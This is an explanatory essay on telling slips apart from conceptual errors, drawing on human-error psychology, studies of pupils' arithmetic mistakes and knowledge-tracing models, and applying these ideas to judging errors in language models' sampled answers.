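# Slips and Misunderstandings: Judging the Reliability of AI Reasoning by the Kind of Error

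## What distinguishes a slip from a conceptual error

Someone makes a slip when they know how to do a task but make a mistake in carrying it out, like an accountant who knows how to add but forgets to carry a one. A conceptual error comes from a wrong or missing understanding of the problem, its concepts or the method it needs. Linguists, psychologists and teachers developed this distinction to describe human errors, and researchers now apply it to artificial intelligence, mainly to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

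The distinction is useful because people with equal scores can make different kinds of error. Clements (1980), in *Analyzing Children's Errors on Written Mathematical Tasks*, describes two grade 8 pupils, John and Charles, who both scored 22 out of 36 on the same test, with fourteen errors each. Interviews based on a method devised by the reading specialist Newman located the point where each boy first went wrong on each question he got wrong. John misread two questions, failed to understand four, and failed to turn four more into a mathematical procedure, so ten of his errors came at or before the choice of method. Of the other four, three were in what Clements calls process skills, the working-out itself, and one was careless. Charles read and understood the questions with little difficulty and chose suitable methods. Six of his errors were in process skills and eight were careless. Clements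 concluded that the boys needed different help, which nobody could have known from their scores alone.

The case shows more about where the boys went wrong than why. Another child in the same article, Elaine, gave $1.93 as the change from $2.00 instead of 93 cents. Clements also puts this error under process skills because Elaine used a faulty procedure. If Elaine believed the procedure was right, her error was conceptual. Charles's six errors could be either slips or conceptual errors. As for the other eight, Clements remarks that calling an error careless is just another way of saying that we don't know why it happened.

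### Slips and mistakes in the psychology of human error

Norman (1981), in *Categorization of Action Slips*, examined roughly 1,000 incidents and defined a slip as an action that the person did not intend. Norman explained slips using schemas, organised units of knowledge that can direct an action. An intention activates a high-level schema, which activates others for the component steps, and each of these triggers its step when the right conditions occur. This lets a practised driver get home while thinking about something else. To go instead to the fish shop, which lies on nearly the same route, the driver needs an extra schema for one turning. If that schema is too weakly active when the turning comes up, the driver follows the habitual route and arrives home without any fish, despite having a sound aim and knowing the roads.

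In what Norman calls a capture error, a familiar habit takes over from the intended action. One person in the collection had recently been playing cards and, while counting pages at a copying machine, went from ten to Jack, Queen, King.

Norman left aside errors in setting goals, making decisions and solving problems. James Reason, a British psychologist, brought them into the same scheme in 1990. The University of New Mexico's *The “Science” of Human Error* quotes definitions in which slips and lapses are failures in executing or storing a sequence of actions, while mistakes are failures of judgement or inference in choosing the objective or the means to it. A lapse is a failure of memory and may not be visible to others. Reason's *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, a later book chapter, illustrates the scheme with examples from medicine. A physician who writes 5 milligrams instead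 of 0.5 has made a slip. Conceptual errors include both rule-based mistakes, such as a physician using the wrong formula to adjust a kidney patient's antibiotic dose, and knowledge-based mistakes, such as a junior doctor not knowing that kidney patients need an adjustment.

The distinction between slips and conceptual errors does not rank them by harm. The National Academies' *Why Do Errors Happen?* describes a slip in which a doctor picks the right drug but writes 10 mg instead of 1 mg. It warns against equating "slip" with "minor", since patients die from slips as well as from mistakes.

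Slips and conceptual errors are not always easy to separate. By Reason's definitions, a slip can occur whether or not the plan was adequate, and a mistake can occur whether or not the actions went to plan, so a single wrong answer can contain both. Errors that come from misjudging the situation are harder to classify. Norman counts it as a slip when someone misreads the state of a program and types text while it is waiting for commands, but the National Academies, summarising Reason, list misjudging the situation among the causes of mistakes. Clements describes a boy called Billy who read "fifty-six minus forty" as "fifty-six minutes forty", added the numbers, and answered "96 hours" because 96 is more than sixty. If Billy knew the word "minus", his error began as a slip in reading, but the rest of his reasoning followed from a wrong understanding of the question.

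Both psychologists define their terms by what the person intended. It is unclear what would count as an intention in a language model, or how to detect one. A definition based on knowledge is easier to apply to a model, because one can at least check whether the model states the method correctly and applies it correctly elsewhere.

### Samples and reasoning traces

A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token and picks one partly at random. This is called sampling, and a complete answer produced this way is a sample. Each chosen token is added to the text the model uses to compute the next one, so a different choice early on can lead to a different method and result.

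Users can often turn the randomness down. At a setting called temperature 0, the model always takes the most probable token, yet the same question often gets different answers, which in theory should not happen. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, explains why. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the sum. Adding 0.1 to an enormous number and then subtracting that number loses the 0.1, but doing the subtraction first preserves it. Servers handle requests from many users in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference is enough to change which one the model picks. According to *The Hidden Math Bug That Makes AI Unpredictable*, Thinking Machines sent one request 1,000 times to a model with 235 billion parameters and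 got 80 different outputs.

Many models also write out their working before they answer. A reader can check this text, called the reasoning trace, as a teacher marks a pupil's working, by finding the first wrong line and deciding what sort of error it is. In both cases, the reader may misjudge the error. Ford, Gillard and Pugh (2019), in *Creating a Taxonomy of Mathematical Errors for Undergraduate Mathematics*, warn that it is often difficult or impossible to diagnose the fault in a student's understanding from a written solution alone. A student who has momentarily forgotten the chain rule in calculus and one who never learned it may hand in the same unfinished line.

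Models are easier to study than pupils in one respect, because an experimenter can ask a model the same question a hundred times under the same conditions. A pupil remembers earlier attempts, but each fresh sample from a model starts with no trace of them. An error is repeated if the same wrong answer comes back every time or nearly every time, and scattered if the wrong answer changes or disappears.

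### Three tests of a slip

The linguist Corder (1967), in *Significance of Learner's Errors*, identifies three marks of a slip in adults speaking their native language. Slips come from tiredness, strong emotion or failures of memory, not from a defect in what the speakers know of the language. They follow no system, and the speakers usually notice them at once and can correct them. Corder calls these slips "mistakes" and keeps "error" for systematic failures, which is nearly the reverse of Reason's usage. Olivier (1989), in *Handling Pupils' Misconceptions*, similarly says that both experts and novices make slips in mathematics sporadically and correct them spontaneously.

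There are three tests to apply to a wrong answer: whether the person or system had the knowledge, whether the error stays away when the question comes up again, and whether a request to look again produces a correction. Corder's adults normally pass all three, but other people and systems can pass one test and fail another, so the easiest test can't replace the other two.

The test closest to the definition of a slip is whether the person has the relevant knowledge, and markers often presume that they do. Gardee and Brodie (2015), in *A teacher's engagement with learner errors in her Grade 9 mathematics classroom*, report a learner who said that 2 goes into 36 thirteen times. They class this as a slip, perhaps a misreading of 36 as 26, because a misunderstanding of division is unlikely at that level. Ford and colleagues class faulty algebra by mathematics undergraduates as slips for much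 the same reason. The presumption is sensible for people who have been taught through a curriculum, but it is weaker for a language model, whose abilities need not build on one another in the order that schools teach them.

Recurrence is a misleading sign of a conceptual error, because slips can be predictable too. Reason's chapter describes "error traps", situations that keep producing the same error in different people. British studies of trains passing signals at danger found that a few signals accounted for a very large share of the cases, which suggests badly placed signals more than bad drivers. The chapter also describes a children's game in which one person asks another for the tree that acorns come from, the noise a frog makes, another word for a funny story, another name for a cape, and what rises from a bonfire, and then asks what the white of an egg is called. Most people say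 "yolk". They know better, but they would presumably say it again if one could wipe their memory of the game and repeat it, as one can with a language model.

Failing to correct an error doesn't prove ignorance either. Norman points out that catching a slip requires some mechanism that compares what happened with what was intended, and that people never detect some of their slips. One speaker in the collection said "badminton" while meaning table tennis, repeated the word when the listener asked "What?", and noticed only when the listener queried it a second time. Reason says, in a passage reproduced by the Flight Safety Foundation, that mistakes are much harder to detect than slips, so a quick correction is some evidence of a slip, though it can also be luck. A pupil who is told that three fractions are in the wrong order, and who then guesses among the other five possible orders, has a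 one in five chance of being right.

Crossing the test of knowledge with the test of recurrence gives four cases.

| | Scattered error | Repeated error |
|---|---|---|
| **Has the knowledge** | Mary writes 83 cents for 93 and corrects it as soon as someone asks how she got it (Clements) | After a run of rhymes, people call the white of an egg the yolk (Reason) |
| **Lacks the knowledge** | John puts the same three fractions in a different wrong order each time and says he guessed (Clements) | A pupil judges 0.532 bigger than 0.62 because 532 is bigger than 62 (Olivier) |

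Most discussions are about Mary's cell and the cell with the decimals. Many errors belong in the second. Clements reports that 2,826 pupils in Victoria gave 199 different wrong answers when subtracting 586 from 940, but 446 was easily the most common. Taking the smaller digit from the larger in every column gives 446. Kurt VanLehn and colleagues found this habit to be common in children's subtraction, according to Education Week (1999).

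People tend to forget that slips can recur and that conceptual errors may not. John had to put a third, a quarter and two-fifths in order of size. From his test paper, Clements guessed that John believed a larger denominator always means a smaller fraction. That rule would put the quarter in the middle, where John had put it. At the interview he put it last, and it emerged that he did not know what the symbol for two-fifths meant. His single wrong answer had looked like a definite misconception, but there was no definite belief behind it. Anyone who judged the error by recurrence alone would have made the opposite mistake and called it a slip.

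Suppose a language model answers 56 whenever it is asked for 7 times 8, and sets out long multiplication correctly for any numbers. In one particular long multiplication, however, it writes 54 for that product in every sample. This is a repeated slip, because the model has both the fact and the method. Its recurrence makes it look like a misunderstanding, but explaining multiplication to the model again would not address the fault.

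A conceptual error can look sporadic across a mixed exercise, even though it would recur every time the pupil met the same question. A pupil who thinks the longer decimal is bigger will be right about decimals of equal length, and right that 0.62 is more than 0.4, but will wrongly say that 0.32 is more than 0.4. Olivier warns that such pupils can score well and take their occasional errors for slips.

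### Two models with the same score

Two hypothetical language models take a test of 100 questions. Model A has a 90 per cent chance of answering each question correctly on every attempt. Model B is always right on 90 of the questions and always wrong on the other ten. Both average 90. B scores exactly 90 on every run, while A's score varies between runs, typically by about three points if its errors are independent. A tester who runs the test once and sees a score of 90 can't tell which model produced it.

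Running both models on the same questions again shows the difference. A will probably get about one question wrong both times and about 18 wrong just once, while B will get the same ten wrong both times and no others. Researchers call the fraction of a model's total error that comes from variation between samples its error-incoherence. It is highest for A, whose errors are all scattered, and lowest for B, whose errors all repeat, with real models somewhere between.

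The two descriptions determine each model's column in the table but not its row. One can make a fair guess at A's row. Blind guessing among four options succeeds a quarter of the time, so a model that answers each question correctly nine times in ten very probably has the knowledge, and most of its errors are slips. B's row is harder to guess. Its ten failures might come from false rules like the one about decimals, or from traps like the egg white, and repeating the same test would only produce the same ten wrong answers. A tester would have to ask B a different question, such as one about the doubtful step alone.

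## How education researchers diagnose pupils' errors

### Newman's interview

In the interview used to distinguish John's errors from Charles's, the interviewer first picks a question the pupil got wrong and has the pupil try it again without help. According to Clements, the interviewer then asks the pupil to read the question aloud, say what it is asking, say how to find the answer, work it out while explaining each step, and write the answer down.

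The requests match five stages that Newman thought a pupil must complete: reading, comprehension, transformation, process skills and encoding. Jane, who asked her teacher which way the wings should go on a "right angel", made a reading error. A boy read without trouble that Sam goes to bed at ten to nine and John fifteen minutes later, but gave John's bedtime as 15, which Clements attributes to comprehension. Transformation means choosing a mathematical procedure. A boy sharing 24 sweets among 12 children knew what he had to find, but he multiplied twelve by twelve and gave each child 144. Encoding means writing the answer in an acceptable form. One boy lost the mark because he wrote "93" for 93 cents.

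Failure at one stage keeps the pupil from reaching the next, so Newman's interviewers recorded only the first stage that went wrong. They did not find out whether a pupil who misread a question could have done the arithmetic. Casey, a mathematics teacher in Melbourne, had interviewers correct each error as it came up and let the pupil carry on. The problems had several steps, such as finding the price of five tyres when three cost $100.02. In 38 per cent of the wrong answers the pupil had made three or more errors, and a single label for the whole answer would have hidden most of them.

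Newman kept carelessness and lack of motivation outside the sequence because they can occur at any stage. A careless pupil may misread a familiar word or write down the wrong digit of a correct answer. Pupils who answered correctly on the second attempt therefore still had to go through all five requests, which helped the interviewer decide whether carelessness or lack of motivation had caused the original error. The requests also made it harder to mistake a lucky guess for a correction, since a pupil who had guessed would struggle to explain the method.

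In 1976 Newman gave a 40-question test to 917 sixth-grade pupils in Melbourne. Within two weeks, she and a team of trainee teachers interviewed 124 of the lowest scorers for about two hours each. The interviewers attributed 47 per cent of these pupils' 3,002 errors to reading, comprehension or transformation, 26 per cent to process skills, 2 per cent to encoding, and the remaining 25 per cent to carelessness or motivation. The pupils' teachers had agreed not to answer questions about the test before the interviews. The pupils repeated over 70 per cent of their errors when interviewed.

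The last two figures seem to fit together. If over 70 per cent of the errors were repeated, fewer than 30 per cent were not, and carelessness could account for most of those. But neither figure gives a reliable count of slips. The 25 per cent includes pupils like Jim, who could have done the questions but wrote random answers because he was sulking after a telling-off. His errors weren't slips, since he wasn't trying. Clements also doesn't specify whether a "repeated" error means the same wrong answer or any wrong answer. John put his fractions in a new wrong order when he tried them again, so his error would count as repeated only if any wrong answer qualifies.

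### Why better pupils can look more careless

Clements also had students at Monash University interview 184 pupils in grade 7, half of them low achievers in mathematics and half of them average. Carelessness or motivation explained 21 per cent of the low achievers' errors and 38 per cent of the average achievers', but the average achievers made fewer such errors per pupil.

| | 92 low achievers | 92 average achievers |
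|---|---|---|
| All errors | 1,437 | 544 |
| Errors from carelessness or motivation | 306 (21%) | 206 (38%) |
| The same, per pupil | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| Other errors, per pupil | 12.3 | 3.7 |

The average achievers made a third fewer careless errors than the low achievers, but 70 per cent fewer errors of other kinds. The careless share went up because everything else went down faster. Another set of Clements's interviews, with 542 pupils of all abilities, shows the same thing across ages. The careless share rose from 22 per cent in grade 5 to 35 per cent in grade 7, while the number of careless errors per pupil was about the same in both grades, at 2.6 and 2.5. (In grade 6 it was higher, at 3.4.)

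Newman's method probably adds to the effect. Interviewers record only the first failure on each question, so they can record a slip in the working only if the pupil understood the question. Pupils who understand more of the questions therefore have more chances to make a recorded slip.

Slips should therefore make up a high share of the errors of anyone who has mastered most of a subject, and that share is a poor guide to how many slips they make. The share also depends on the test and the pupils. Ellerton and Clements (1992), in *Implications of Newman Research for the Issue of "What Is Basic in School Mathematics?"*, bring together five later studies from Papua New Guinea, India, Malaysia and Thailand, in which carelessness accounted for between 12 and 21 per cent of errors. Over 60 per cent of the errors in those studies began at reading, comprehension or transformation, compared with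 only about 15 per cent in an Australian study of pupils in grades 10 and 11.

### What an interviewer can and cannot know

An interviewer calls an error careless by elimination, when the pupil turns out to be able to do everything the question needs. Nobody has seen the lapse happen, which is why Clements remarked on the word "careless". Casey more candidly called the category "unknown block", and it covered 21 per cent of the errors in Casey's study.

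The German educator Hendrik Radatz listed five sources of error: difficulties with language, difficulties with spatial information, gaps in facts and concepts, rigid thinking or wrong associations, and the use of irrelevant rules. Because these interact, and the same error can come from different lines of thought, Radatz concluded that a definite classification by cause seems impossible. Clements calls this pessimistic and replies that Newman's and Casey's schemes had produced data of a kind that earlier research had not. Clements is right about the data, but this doesn't resolve Radatz's objection, because a scheme can classify thousands of errors and still get many of them wrong. Clements reports no check on whether two interviewers would classify the same error alike.

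Radatz's objection is hardest to meet when the researcher has only the written answer. Clements imagines a child who has to give the time 115 minutes before 1.00 p.m. and writes 11.55, when the right answer is 11.05. The child may have turned 115 minutes into an hour and 55 minutes, taken off the hour to reach twelve, and reasoned that the remaining 55 minutes made it 11.55. Or the child may have known what to do but copied the 55 by accident. Clements says that inferring a child's thinking from written responses alone is "little more than guesswork".

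Interviews can narrow down the cause of an error, but they don't always settle it. Ellerton and Clements describe an 11-year-old Malaysian girl who was asked how much of a pizza two people ate if one had a quarter and the other had two-thirds. She answered "All". When interviewed, she said that the problem called for adding, drew a quarter of a pizza, then added another line and labelled two of the parts as thirds. Ellerton and Clements class this as a transformation error, because she understood the question but had no suitable strategy. Someone else might say that her strategy was fine but she didn't know thirds have to be equal. The error is conceptual under both explanations, so the choice between them matters more for teaching her than for counting slips.

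It can also be unclear whether a pupil has the knowledge in the first place. Clements gave 126 sixth-graders a test that included the sum 1 − ¼ and, later, a question about how much of a cake is left after someone takes one of four equal parts. Only 57 got the sum right, but 98 got the cake question right. At another school Clements swapped the order of the questions, and 55 of 105 pupils got the sum right and 96 the cake question. At least 41 pupils in each school could therefore take a quarter from a whole when asked about a cake but not when given the sum. An interviewer who asked them only about the cake would call their wrong sums careless, while one who asked only about the sum would say they didn't understand fractions.

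### Bugs in subtraction

A researcher can learn much more from a whole page of answers than from one, because the same fault may appear in all of them. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a boy who, whenever a column came to ten or more, wrote down the 1 that he should have carried and forgot the units digit. For much of a school year, his teacher believed that his errors in arithmetic were random. In one word problem, he had to add 2975 and 1828. Five and eight made 13, so he wrote 1. Seven and two made 9. Nine and eight made 17, so he wrote 1 again, and two and one made 3. His answer was 3191 instead of 4803. The teacher, who saw only the answer, assumed that he had trouble with word problems as well.

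VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, credits Brown and Burton with a precise way to describe such faults. They treated each one as a bug, a small change to a correct procedure, as in a computer program. One bug in subtraction affects borrowing across a zero. To work out 305 − 117, a pupil needs ten more units but finds a 0 in the tens column, so has to borrow from the hundreds. In the correct procedure, the 3 becomes 2, the 0 becomes 9, and the 5 becomes 15, which gives 188. A pupil with the bug forgets to change the 0 to 9. The units still come out as 8, but the tens column is now 0 − 1, so the pupil borrows from the hundreds again, turning the 2 into 1, and writes 9 in the tens. Nothing remains in the hundreds column, and the answer is 98. The same pupil will get 315 − 117 right, because there is no zero to borrow across.

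A bug thus predicts which questions the pupil will get wrong and the exact digits of the wrong answers. Brown and VanLehn (1980), in *Repair Theory*, rely on this to separate bugs from slips. They accept that a pupil has a bug only when it accounts for the answers to an entire test, which random errors are very unlikely to do. They also take bugs to reflect mistaken beliefs about the skill, which makes bugs conceptual errors.

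Some bugs have a fairly clear origin in teaching. Six pupils in VanLehn's data always borrowed from the leftmost column, so they worked out 365 − 109 as 166 instead of 256. Every curriculum VanLehn knew of introduced borrowing with two-column sums, where the leftmost column is also the one next to the units. The pupils had inferred a rule that fitted all of those examples but was wrong.

Burton wrote a program, Debuggy, to search pupils' answers for known bugs, alone and in combination. VanLehn reports that it found them in 375 of 1,147 subtraction tests, about a third. The most common bug, taking the smaller digit from the larger, explained 103 of the tests by itself. In the main sample of 1,013 tests, 98 had no errors and 198 had only slips, but Debuggy could not diagnose another 377. VanLehn says most of these contained too many slips for the program to find a pattern.

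Some of the apparent disorder came from bugs that nobody had thought of. VanLehn and two other analysts had gone through the tests by hand and were confident that few bugs remained to be found. VanLehn then built a computer model of how pupils learn subtraction and added 44 of the bugs it produced to Debuggy's list. Six of them turned up in the same tests. A program that works from a list will always miss bugs that aren't on it. Feldman, Cho and colleagues (2018), in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics*, tried to avoid this problem with a system that infers from a pupil's answers how the pupil has wrongly combined basic skills.

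### How long a bug lasts

If bugs are conceptual errors, a pupil who has one on Monday should still have it on Tuesday. VanLehn tested this by giving 67 third-grade pupils subtraction tests on two consecutive days, with no teaching in between. Each question on one test had a close match on the other.

| Errors over the two days | Pupils |
|---|---|
| None on either day | 3 |
| Slips only | 32 |
| The same bugs on both days, with only the slips changing | 3 |
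| Trouble at the same steps, with different ways round it | 12 |
| Trouble at steps that caused none on the other day | 13 |
| Errors that VanLehn could not explain | 4 |

Twenty-eight pupils had some fault in their procedure. The others made only slips or no errors, except for four whose errors could not be analysed. Stable bugs and slips could fully explain the errors of only three of the 28, though some of the rest kept one bug while another changed. VanLehn also writes that only 4 per cent of bugs stayed stable, which appears to refer to the same three pupils out of 67, and mentions a study by Bunderson that found no stable bugs.

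Brown and VanLehn's repair theory explains how a bug can change while the pupil's knowledge stays the same. A pupil who has learned only part of a procedure sometimes reaches a step that seems impossible, called an impasse. A computer program would stop there, but a pupil usually improvises a way round it, called a repair, and carries on.

Suppose a pupil who has never learned to borrow from a zero has to work out 507 − 28. The units column needs a ten from the next column, but that column has a 0, and the pupil knows that you can't take 1 from 0. VanLehn describes three ways out:

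- The pupil skips the step, turning the 7 into 17 without taking anything away from the tens, and gets 489.
- The pupil takes the 1 from the 5 instead and leaves the 0 alone. The tens column then needs a second 1 from the hundreds, and the answer is 389.
- The pupil gives up on borrowing in that column, takes 7 from 8, and gets 481.

The right answer is 479. Debuggy would diagnose a different bug from each of the three wrong answers, but the same piece of knowledge is missing in all three cases. A pupil who picks a different repair next time will seem to have swapped one bug for another, which VanLehn calls bug migration. Repair theory predicted bug migration before anyone had observed it.

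One pupil's papers show both stability and migration. The pupil took the same test twice, two days apart, and both times had the bug in borrowing across a zero. In columns with a 0 on top, the pupil wrote 0 as the answer on the first test, except in one column, where the pupil copied the bottom digit. On the second test, the pupil switched back and forth between these two responses.

The evidence for this account has limits. Debuggy can't recognise a migrating bug, so VanLehn sorted the 67 pupils by hand, and admits to hoping for bugs that would confirm the theory, a bias that a program would not have. VanLehn's model, which includes repair theory, produced only 25 of the 76 bugs that pupils actually showed. The theory also predicts that a pupil will have trouble at the same steps on both days, so it does not explain the 13 pupils whose trouble came and went.

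Even so, the results weaken the rule that conceptual errors repeat. If a pupil answered 507 − 28 with 489, then 389, then 481, a tester looking for the same wrong answer would suspect a slip. It is safer to check whether the errors occur on the same kind of question. A pupil who borrows correctly except across a zero has a gap in understanding that step, even if the wrong answers differ.

That check also misses some misunderstandings, because they sometimes give the right answer. VanLehn reports a suggestion by Derek Sleeman that certain pupils follow a vague rule of writing down one of the two digits in any column that contains a zero. For 5 − 0, such a pupil sometimes writes 5 and sometimes 0. The error comes and goes as a slip would, and VanLehn found pupils who behaved this way. Repeating the sum would not distinguish them from pupils who are careless with zeros, but asking them to explain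 the column as they work, as Newman's interviewers did, might well reveal the rule.

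## Estimating the chance that a wrong answer was a slip

Interviews take hours, and tutoring software has to judge thousands of answers with nobody to question the pupils. Its designers have therefore tried to calculate, from the record of right and wrong answers alone, how likely a pupil is to know a skill. The same calculation gives the chance that a particular wrong answer was a slip.

### Bayesian Knowledge Tracing

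Corbett and Anderson introduced the best-known method, Bayesian Knowledge Tracing, in 1995 for a tutor that taught programming. It handles one skill at a time and supposes that a pupil either knows the skill or doesn't. Four probabilities describe each skill:

- initial knowledge, the chance that a pupil knows the skill before the first question
- learning, the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill picks it up from one question
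- slip, the chance that a pupil who knows the skill answers wrongly
- guess, the chance that a pupil who doesn't know the skill answers correctly

Beck and Chang (2007) point out in *Identifiability* that the last two reflect not only carelessness and luck but also partial knowledge, rules that only sometimes work and, in a program that listens to children read, marking errors by the speech recogniser.

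Suppose each pupil has a 0.8 chance of knowing the skill at the start, the slip probability is 0.1, the guess probability is 0.2, and nobody learns along the way. Of 1,000 pupils, 800 know the skill and 200 don't. On the first question, 80 of the 800 slip and 160 of the 200 fail to guess the answer. Of these 240 wrong answers, 80 came from pupils who know the skill, so a wrong answer lowers the probability that a pupil knows the skill from 0.8 to about 0.33.

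Now follow those 240 pupils. On the next question, 72 of the 80 who know the skill answer correctly, and so do 32 of the 160 who don't, which puts the probability at 0.69 for anyone who got it right. After a second right answer about 65 and 6 remain, and the probability is 0.91. In general, if L is the probability of knowledge before an answer, S the slip probability and G the guess probability, the new value is

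after a wrong answer: L × S / [L × S + (1 − L) × (1 − G)]

after a right answer: L × (1 − S) / [L × (1 − S) + (1 − L) × G]

By definition, a pupil who knows the skill but answers wrongly has slipped. So 0.33 is also the chance that the first answer was a slip, based on that answer alone, and 0.91 is the chance after including the two right answers. These figures depend heavily on the assumed slip probability. If it were 0.02 instead of 0.1, they would be 0.09 and 0.71.

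Real pupils learn, so the method adds a learning step after each answer. If T is the learning probability, L becomes L + (1 − L) × T. A T of 0.1 would raise the 0.33 to 0.40. Learning makes it harder to judge an earlier error, because a pupil who later answers correctly may have learned the skill after the error. With T at 0.1, the two right answers in the example would raise the chance that the first error was a slip to only 0.76.

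### Different parameters for the same answers

Software usually chooses the four probabilities that best fit the answers of many pupils. Beck and Chang showed that very different probabilities can fit equally well. The first four rows of the table are theirs, and the last two follow from them.

| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial knowledge | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.01 |
| Learning | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
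| Guess | 0.00 | 0.30 | 0.53 |
| Slip | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Right answers to the first question | 53% | 53% | 53% |
| Chance that a wrong first answer was a slip | 6% | 4% | 0.1% |

All three sets predict the same percentage of right answers at every stage of practice, but they give different estimates of what the pupils know. Beck and Chang calculate that pupils would need 24 practice questions to master the skill under the first set and 32 under the third. A wrong first answer is about 60 times as likely to be a slip under the first set as under the third, even though the slip probability is the same in both.

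Van de Sande (2013), in *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model*, explains how this happens. Averaged over many pupils, the chance of a right answer after j rounds of practice is

1 − S − (1 − S − G) × (1 − L₀) × (1 − T)^j

where L₀ is the initial knowledge. G and L₀ appear only in the product in the middle, so a higher guess probability can make up for lower initial knowledge without changing the curve.

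This problem arises with averages, and individual records can avoid it. Under the first set, nobody guesses correctly, so all the pupils who got the first question right must know the skill, and 95 per cent of them will get the second right. Only 58 per cent will do so under the third set, because most of those who got the first question right were lucky. Van de Sande concludes that the ambiguity disappears when one fits the method to individual sequences containing both right and wrong answers. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) likewise finds that the answers determine the parameters under mild conditions.

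They also point out that the best-fitting parameters can contradict what their names mean. If the slip and guess probabilities add up to more than one, for instance, pupils who know a skill do worse in the model than pupils who don't. Doroudi and Brunskill show that such contradictions can arise when pupils don't learn in the way the method assumes.

Predictive accuracy doesn't guarantee plausible parameters. Beck and Chang fitted the method to about 1.95 million words that 360 children read aloud to a tutoring program. One version implied that a child would need to encounter the word "twist" 22,313 times to master it. Another, which started from reasonable expectations about how children learn, implied 15 times. The two versions predicted new answers about equally well, scoring 0.614 and 0.620 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

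### Judging an error by the next two answers

Ordinary knowledge tracing uses the same slip probability for every answer on a skill. In 2008 Baker, Corbett and Aleven proposed a contextual slip model, which estimates the probability separately for each wrong answer, based on the next two questions on the same skill. If the pupil probably knew the skill beforehand and gets both questions right, the wrong answer was probably a slip. If the pupil seemed not to know the skill and gets both wrong, the first error probably came from ignorance too. *Detecting Carelessness through Contextual Estimation of Slip Probabilities among Students* (San Pedro, Baker and Rodrigo, 2011) applied the method to pupils in the United States and the Philippines who used a tutor for scatterplots.

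*Carelessness Detection using Performance Factor Analysis* (Zhang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) describes some practical limits of the method. It can't score the last two answers on any skill, because too few answers follow them. It also works badly when questions need several skills at once. Suppose a pupil fails a question that needs skills A, B and C. If the next question needs A and C, and the one after needs A and D, neither is a fair test of whether the pupil could have answered the first.

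Zhang and colleagues therefore built an alternative and compared the two methods on records from 181 middle-school pupils who played a game about decimals. Each question needed a single skill, so both methods applied. The pupils answered 16,649 questions and got 6,008 wrong on the first attempt. The comparison covers the 4,880 errors that the contextual slip model could score.

The alternative uses a pupil's earlier successes and failures on the skill to predict whether the pupil will answer correctly. It then adds 17 other features, such as how long the pupil took, how that compares with other pupils' times, and whether the last answer was right. The estimate of carelessness is the part of the prediction that comes from these added features, reversed to predict errors.

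The contextual slip model counts an error as careless only if the pupil had the knowledge to answer correctly, which matches what a slip is. The alternative counts an error as careless if the behaviour around it tends to go with wrong answers, whatever the pupil knows. It could therefore count an error as careless when a pupil rushes through a question without understanding it, even though that error is not a slip.

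| | Contextual slip model | Behavioural alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Average chance that an error was careless | 0.469 | 0.473 |
| Distribution of the estimates | Mostly near 0 or 1 | Mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 |
| "Careless" pupils' scores on a test straight after the game | Higher | Lower |
| Their scores about a week later | Higher | Lower, but not significantly |
| Correlation with exploiting the game's feedback to get by | −0.86 | 0.22 |
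| Correlation with confusion or frustration | −0.87 | 0.27 |

The two methods gave almost the same average, but their estimates for individual errors correlated at −0.21, so errors that one method rated as more careless tended to get slightly lower ratings from the other. The two sets of estimates also had opposite relationships with test scores, even after Zhang and colleagues accounted for how much the pupils knew at the end of the game.

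They suspect that the contextual slip model finds carelessness mainly in strong pupils because it counts an error as careless only if the pupil has the relevant knowledge. Their averaging probably contributes too, because averaging the estimates over a pupil's wrong answers gives the share of errors that were slips, and that share was also higher among the better pupils in Clements's interviews. The behavioural estimate has a different weakness, because some of its 17 features describe the question, such as whether pupils type the answer or click on it, and few people would call an effect of the answer format carelessness.

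Zhang and colleagues don't claim to know which definition is right, because there is no independent record of which errors were careless. Observers who watch replays of pupils' work have not been able to identify carelessness confidently. Teachers often feel they can, but only when they see the working step by step. Zhang and colleagues suggest asking pupils about an error right after they make it, though this would bring back part of the interview that the software was meant to replace.

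### Applying the estimates to language models

Some of these difficulties disappear with a language model. Because samples are independent, a later right answer can't be the result of practice, so the learning probability is zero. A tester can also repeat the same question instead of looking for different ones that require exactly the same skills.

However, the assumption that a model either has the knowledge or lacks it becomes more troublesome. Suppose a language model gets a question right in 60 samples out of 100. With the probabilities from the worked example, the odds that it has the knowledge are more than 4,000 to 1. If it gets 55 right instead, the odds are more than 10,000 to 1 that it doesn't, even though a difference of five in 100 is ordinary chance variation. The result changes so much because the calculation assumes that a model is right either 90 per cent of the time or 20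 per cent of the time, and this model's accuracy lies between the two.

Repeated slips also distort the estimate. The hypothetical model that always writes 54 for 7 times 8 in one particular long multiplication has the skill, but three samples of that question would lower the estimated probability that it does from 0.8 to below 0.01.

Researchers have begun to apply related methods to real language models, but mostly to compare the models' skills rather than to diagnose single errors. *BEAGLE* (2026) uses knowledge tracing itself, on an AI agent that imitates a student learning to program. The estimates determine whether the agent's instructions describe a skill as unknown, partly known or mastered. The slip probability of 0.05 is an assumption taken from earlier work, not a finding about the agent.

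Cognitive diagnosis models leave out the learning step and handle many skills at once. They use a table of the skills each question needs. *From Scores to Skills* (2025) applies them to language models for finance, using a table that experts drew up. In *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models*, Liu, Xu and Gu (2026) built their table automatically, by grouping questions with similar wording and solutions and then revising the groups to fit the models' answers. They used 903 hard mathematics questions and 2,765 openly available language models. The models answered 26 per cent of the questions correctly on average, and most belong to families that newer models have since overtaken.

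Their version gives each question its own slip and guess probabilities, and a language model counts as having the knowledge only if it has every skill the question requires. The guess probability averaged 0.15. The slip probability averaged about a half (0.47 or 0.53, depending on how one reads the notation). Taken literally, language models with all the necessary skills still failed about half the time. If a model had an even chance of having the skills, more than a third of its wrong answers would be slips.

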